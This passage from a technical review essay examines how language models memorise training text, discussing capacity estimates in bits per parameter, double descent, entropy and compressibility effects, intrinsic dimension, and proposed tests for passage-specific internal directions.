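Morris and colleagues then trained models on 64-token passages from web pages, after removing duplicates. A passage of real text takes fewer bits to store because a model can predict part of it from general knowledge of the language. Assuming that this knowledge leaves four bits of uncertainty per token, a passage takes 256 bits and the same model reaches capacity at about 98,000 passages. The researchers report that error on new text rose as datasets approached capacity, then began to fall at around 100,000 passages, depending on the model's size, a pattern called double descent.

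Their explanation is that a full model has to save space by sharing information between examples, which leads it to general patterns. They also found double descent on random strings, where the only pattern is that all tokens are equally common. The error there can only have fallen because the models became less confident in wrong predictions. Some of the improvement on real text may have the same cause.

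Morris and colleagues measured memorisation of real text against a larger, better reference model, and found that it also fell once the dataset was large enough. The measure itself could cause part of this fall. Suppose the small model's general knowledge gives a passage probability $2^{-300}$, and storing 40 bits about the passage raises this to $2^{-260}$. If the reference model gives the passage a higher probability, $2^{-256}$, the measure counts no memorisation, even though the small model has stored 40 bits about that passage.

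### Bits available per passage

The capacity estimate also helps predict whether anyone can tell which passages a model trained on. A simple test classifies a passage as training data if the model's error on it is below a cut-off. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for the test's success to results from small models, then used it to choose dataset sizes for two larger ones, with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters. The first column below gives each model's capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter, divided by the number of training passages. The scores are F1 scores, which account for both missed passages and false alarms. Random guessing gets 0.5.

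| Capacity per passage | Predicted score | 124 million parameters | 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Large commercial models have much less capacity per passage. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which leaves about 0.12 bits for each 64-token passage. Such a model can't memorise the average passage, but it can still memorise a few repeated passages by using thousands of bits on them and almost none on the rest.

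When the dataset was large and free of duplicates, the models still completed some training passages word for word from a 32-token prompt. They did the same for passages outside the training data about equally often.

### Capacity or recurrence

Write $C$ for a model's capacity in bits and $b$ for the number of bits needed to store one example. Storage runs out at

$$T = \frac{C}{b}.$$

Under the recurrence rule from the toy autoencoder, the switch to features happens at about $T = 10/p$ instead, which depends on the data and not on the number of parameters. Feature sparsity affects the two thresholds very differently. The table uses the toy data, which has 10,000 features with ten active in each example, and the number of parameters is fixed unless otherwise noted.

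| Change | Capacity threshold | Recurrence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many parameters | Doubles | No change |
| Features ten times rarer, $k$ fixed | Falls by 23% | Ten times higher |
| Ten times as many features, $p$ fixed | Ten times lower | No change |

When features are rarer, each example takes slightly more storage because there are more possibilities to choose from, so storage runs out sooner. Rarer features also take longer to recur. Between the two thresholds, a network has too many examples to store and too few appearances of each feature to learn from. This seems to match the middle range where the toy autoencoder did badly.

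The toy autoencoder had 30,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits each, they could hold about 950 of its examples, counting only which features are active. This roughly agrees with the original experiment, where the middle range began at about 700 examples. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the middle range began at about 100 examples in Jermyn's network of the same size, and the 3.6-bit figure comes from a very different kind of network.

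In ordinary text, common features recur long before a model runs out of storage. A word that makes up one token in 10,000 appears about 64 times in 10,000 passages of 64 tokens each. The model in the worked example could store all those passages in about a tenth of its capacity. By the recurrence rule, it should be learning how the word behaves in general while it memorises them.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, tested the order of events with a small grammar of 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Five of the categories always appear in the same order, giving 100,000 possible five-token cores. A token from the sixth category comes either before or after the core. They trained models on 50,000 of the cores, each in 20 versions, and tested them on others.

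A model that knows nothing needs $6\log_2 60 = 35.4$ bits to encode a string. One that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which cores were in the training set, needs

$$1 + 6\log_2 10 = 20.9 \text{ bits}.$$

If a model encodes its training strings in fewer than 20.9 bits, it must have memorised something about them. For all three model sizes, the number of bits needed for training strings and for new strings first fell together towards 20.9. The models learned the categories before they treated training strings differently from new ones. Later, the larger models encoded training strings in fewer than 20.9 bits and got worse at encoding new ones.

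Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that models generalise only after their memory is full. It is good evidence against that view as a description of training, but the final results fit the capacity threshold well. Specifying which half of the 100,000 cores was in the training set takes about 100,000 bits. The three models have roughly 1,900, 30,000 and 210,000 parameters, based on the layouts that Wang and colleagues describe.

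| Hidden width | Approximate capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Training strings preferred to a new string |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7,000 bits | Slightly over half |
| 32 | 110,000 bits | About 88% |
| 64 | 750,000 bits | Almost all |

The smallest model had far too little capacity to memorise the list of cores, and it kept its general knowledge to the end. The largest model had far more capacity than it needed to memorise the list.

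Morris and colleagues compared datasets of different sizes after a fixed, very long training run. In a million steps, a model trains on each passage in a dataset of 10,000 about 200,000 times. It could have learned general patterns early and lost them by the end, as the larger models did on the artificial grammar. If so, capacity would determine how much a model can memorise if training continues, and recurrence would help determine what it learns first.

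### Complex passages and repetition

The capacity formula suggests that passages with more information should be harder to memorise. Arnold (2025) tested this in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, using GPT-Neo models with 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. He grouped 150-token passages from the models' training data by their number of exact duplicates, and tested for memorisation by extraction.

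To estimate intrinsic dimension, Arnold passed each text through BERT, an older Google language model, which turns every token into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The points usually lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. The method compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. On a surface with $d$ dimensions, the share of points whose second neighbour is more than $x$ times as far away as the first is about

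$$x^{-d}.$$

A quarter of the points have a ratio above 2 in two dimensions, but only one in 512 do in nine. A passage from a website's privacy policy had an intrinsic dimension of 2.08, while a travel description of hippos, crocodiles and a town on a bay had 9.07.

| Copies in the training data | Larger models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Complex passages memorised less | Complex passages memorised less |
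| 10 to 99 | Complex passages memorised less, but the effect is weaker | Complex passages memorised slightly more |
| 100 to 999 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |

The results for rarely repeated passages fit the capacity argument, but the reversal in small models doesn't, because a model with less room should have the most trouble with passages that need more bits. Arnold suggests that small models can't compress complex passages and so memorise them instead. The reversal is also slight and may not be reliable. Arnold sorted the passages into 25 groups by dimension, so if each row of the table came from 1,000 passages, each group had 40. If 10% of a group were memorised, the standard error of that percentage would be nearly five percentage points.

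Near-duplicates are a more serious problem, because Arnold counted only exact copies and acknowledges that near-copies account for most memorised text. The same privacy policy appears on many websites with only the company's name changed, while a description of a particular bay probably has few near-copies. Passages with low intrinsic dimension may therefore be easier to memorise because the models have seen more versions of them. To separate complexity from repetition, a researcher would also have to match passages on their number of near-duplicates.

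### The Entropy-Memorization Law

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Memorization Law*, reported a much tidier relationship. They gave OLMo models 100 tokens of training text and compared each model's continuation with the next 50 tokens of that text. Their memorisation score is an edit distance, the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. A score of 0 means perfect reproduction and 50 means nothing matches, so a high score means little memorisation.

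At first they calculated the entropy of each 50-token continuation from how often each token occurred in it. This correlated only moderately with the score, at 0.58. They then put all the continuations with the same score into one pool and calculated a single entropy for each pool. For OLMo-2 7B, the pools lay close to a line,

$$\text{entropy} \approx 3.7 + 0.14 \times \text{edit distance},$$

with a correlation of 0.945. The correlation was 0.972 for OLMo-1B. In a later, peer-reviewed version, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, found similar lines for other model families and renamed the law a "linearity". They state that it can't predict how well a model has memorised any single passage.

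Pooling may also create part of the trend. Few continuations have a low edit distance, so their pools are much smaller, and entropy estimated from a small sample tends to be too low. For OLMo-2 7B, the pool of perfectly reproduced continuations contained only about 1,000 different tokens, a fiftieth of the vocabulary. The 2025 version reports that this pool lies well off the line for both OLMo models. The law is therefore least accurate for exact copies, which most people would call memorised.

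A larger problem is that text the model has never seen can produce the same kind of line. The correlation was 0.965 for test questions published after OLMo-2's training data were collected. Huang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure memorisation for those questions. For Pythia, another open model, they compared text from its training set with text left out of it, and fitted a line to each.

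| Source of text | Intercept, training text | Intercept, unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 3.99 | −2.05 |
| Recent scientific papers | 1.16 | −0.91 |
| Wikipedia | 2.89 | 3.01 |
| All sources | 6.17 | 6.30 |

The lines for Wikipedia and for all sources were nearly the same whether or not Pythia had trained on the text, so most of the relationship probably reflects how easy the text is to predict. For example, a table full of zeros has low entropy, so a model can continue it correctly without having seen it.

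The evidence on compressibility is also mixed. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that the examples easiest to memorise were clearly more compressible and more predictable. But when Huang, Yang and colleagues replaced entropy with the compression rate from zlib, a standard compression program, the pooled correlation was only −0.26.

### When high entropy makes memorising faster

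*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports the opposite trend for random strings. Models predicted low-entropy strings better at first, by guessing common letters, but took longer to memorise them than high-entropy strings. To check whether alphabet size was responsible, the researchers kept all 26 letters but made "a" more common, which lowered the entropy to match that of strings from smaller alphabets. The results hardly changed.

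This is one of the few experiments on language models that separates the number of features from their frequencies. If each letter counts as a feature, all these strings had the same number of features, and making the letter frequencies less equal was enough to slow memorisation.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns how closely a model's output matches a text and the other concerns how quickly the model memorises a string. A model that has memorised nothing will guess about half the letters correctly if the string uses two equally common letters, and about 4% if it uses 26. Its edit distance will therefore be lower on the two-letter string, although it may take longer to memorise that string.

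Álvarez Lucendo's (2026) master's thesis, *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, proposes an explanation for the difference in speed. To continue a memorised string, a model has to recognise where it is in the string, and rare tokens make this easier. Identifying a position in a random string of 1,000 letters takes about ten preceding letters if the alphabet has two letters, but only two or three if it has 26. In Álvarez Lucendo's synthetic data, models memorised sequences faster when fewer earlier tokens were needed to determine the continuation. In one setting they memorised random tokens faster than natural language.

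The same description fits the toy autoencoder's data. With 700 examples and $p = 0.001$, an active feature appears in 0.7 other examples on average, so a single feature often identifies the example. With 10,000 examples, it appears in about ten others, and identifying the example usually takes two features. A feature that appears in more examples is easier to learn as a general pattern but less useful for recognising any one of them.

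Evidence from real text partly supports this. Álvarez Lucendo recounts that Morris and colleagues found a language model disproportionately memorised passages with rare, distinctive tokens. The most distinctive of 260,000 training passages, a run of Japanese words, was the third most memorised, and the model could recite all of it from one token. But when Álvarez Lucendo inserted unique identifiers into natural text, he found no detectable effect on memorisation. Ordinary prose probably already has so many identifying clues that one more makes little difference.

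An opening helps a model recite a passage only if it narrows down what comes next. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that memorisation is less likely when many different continuations can follow the same beginning. A passage can therefore contain rare words and still be hard for a model to recite from a stock opening such as "Dear Sir or Madam".

### Languages of high and low entropy

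Ghosh and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about real text by training models on artificial languages with known grammars. In one grammar, each rule has two options, chosen 95% and 5% of the time. Each choice has 0.29 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit if the options were equally likely, so changing the probabilities can change a language's entropy without changing the number of rules. In a low-entropy language, some strings recur often and others are rare.

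They counted memorised strings at the point in training when the model best predicted new strings. They used the same two measures as before, a fixed error threshold (here 0.2) and contextual memorisation, which compares the model with one trained without the string.

| Language | Error below 0.2 | Better than any model trained without the string |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy | None memorised | Nearly all memorised |
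| Low entropy | Nearly all memorised | A sizeable share memorised |

Suppose a model trained without a high-entropy string reaches an error of 1.5 on it at best, and training on the string lowers the error to 1.2. The string is memorised under the contextual measure, but its error is still far above the fixed threshold of 0.2. A low-entropy string might have an error of 0.15 without training on it and 0.16 with training, so it passes the fixed threshold even though training did not lower its error. Whether entropy raises or lowers memorisation therefore depends on the definition, even when the researcher knows every feature and its frequency.

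The effect of more data also depends on the measure of memorisation. When Ghosh and colleagues increased a training set from 16 strings to 1,024, the model became better at predicting new strings, and more training strings fell below the fixed threshold and so counted as memorised. But contextual memorisation decreased, because a model trained without a given string could now predict it better. Bombari and Mondelli found the same pattern in images.

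By the contextual measure, the model memorised the most frequent tenth of strings and the least frequent tenth about equally. Strings of equal frequency differed in how easily the model memorised them, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this is why removing duplicates from the training data worked less well than their method, which adapts during training. It temporarily drops the strings the model already predicts best, and brings them back if the model starts to forget them. The method reduced contextual memorisation, and error on new strings was the same or lower.

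### Looking for one passage inside a model

All these studies judge memorisation by a model's predictions. Henighan and colleagues make a more specific claim about data-point features, that each is an internal direction representing one training example. Nobody seems to have tested this directly in a language model that learned its representations through ordinary training.

The closest work involves components that serve many passages or that researchers assigned in advance. According to Álvarez Lucendo, Stoehr and colleagues found that memorisation in a small GPT-Neo model often depended on a few rare tokens in the prompt, and that one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) did most of the processing of those tokens. That head helps with recall in general, so it isn't a data-point feature. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of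 theory about language models, describes a method called Memorization Sinks that gives each training sequence its own "memorization neurons". This shows that a model can keep passages separate if its designers arrange it, but not that a model does so by itself.

Wang and colleagues examined internal representations, though not those of single passages. In a second artificial language, any token from one category could precede any token from another, and each pair occurred at most once in training. The researchers gave the models artificial tokens made by blending the average representations of two categories. Early in training, a blend close to one category's average produced that category's predictions. Late in training, the largest model no longer made those predictions, even from the category's exact average, although it still predicted fairly well from real tokens. Its knowledge had covered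 a whole region of representations, but now covered only the tokens it had trained on. This resembles the toy autoencoder's change between examples and features, in reverse, but it doesn't show that any pair had its own direction.

Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to a direct test because they split a model's activity into many directions, and a researcher could look for one that is active only on a single passage. But a sparse autoencoder is also trained on finite data, so it might learn a data-point feature that the language model doesn't have. Leaving the passage out of the autoencoder's training data would prevent this, but the autoencoder might then miss a direction that the language model does have.

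A more convincing test would insert random passages into the training data of one model and leave them out of an otherwise identical one. If the first model had a direction for a passage, removing that direction should stop it from reciting the passage without affecting its recall of the others. Researchers would also have to check whether the direction responds to a rare phrase from the passage when that phrase appears elsewhere, since it might represent only the phrase. If the surrounding text came from an artificial grammar, they could vary the number of features and their frequency separately and see when such directions appear.
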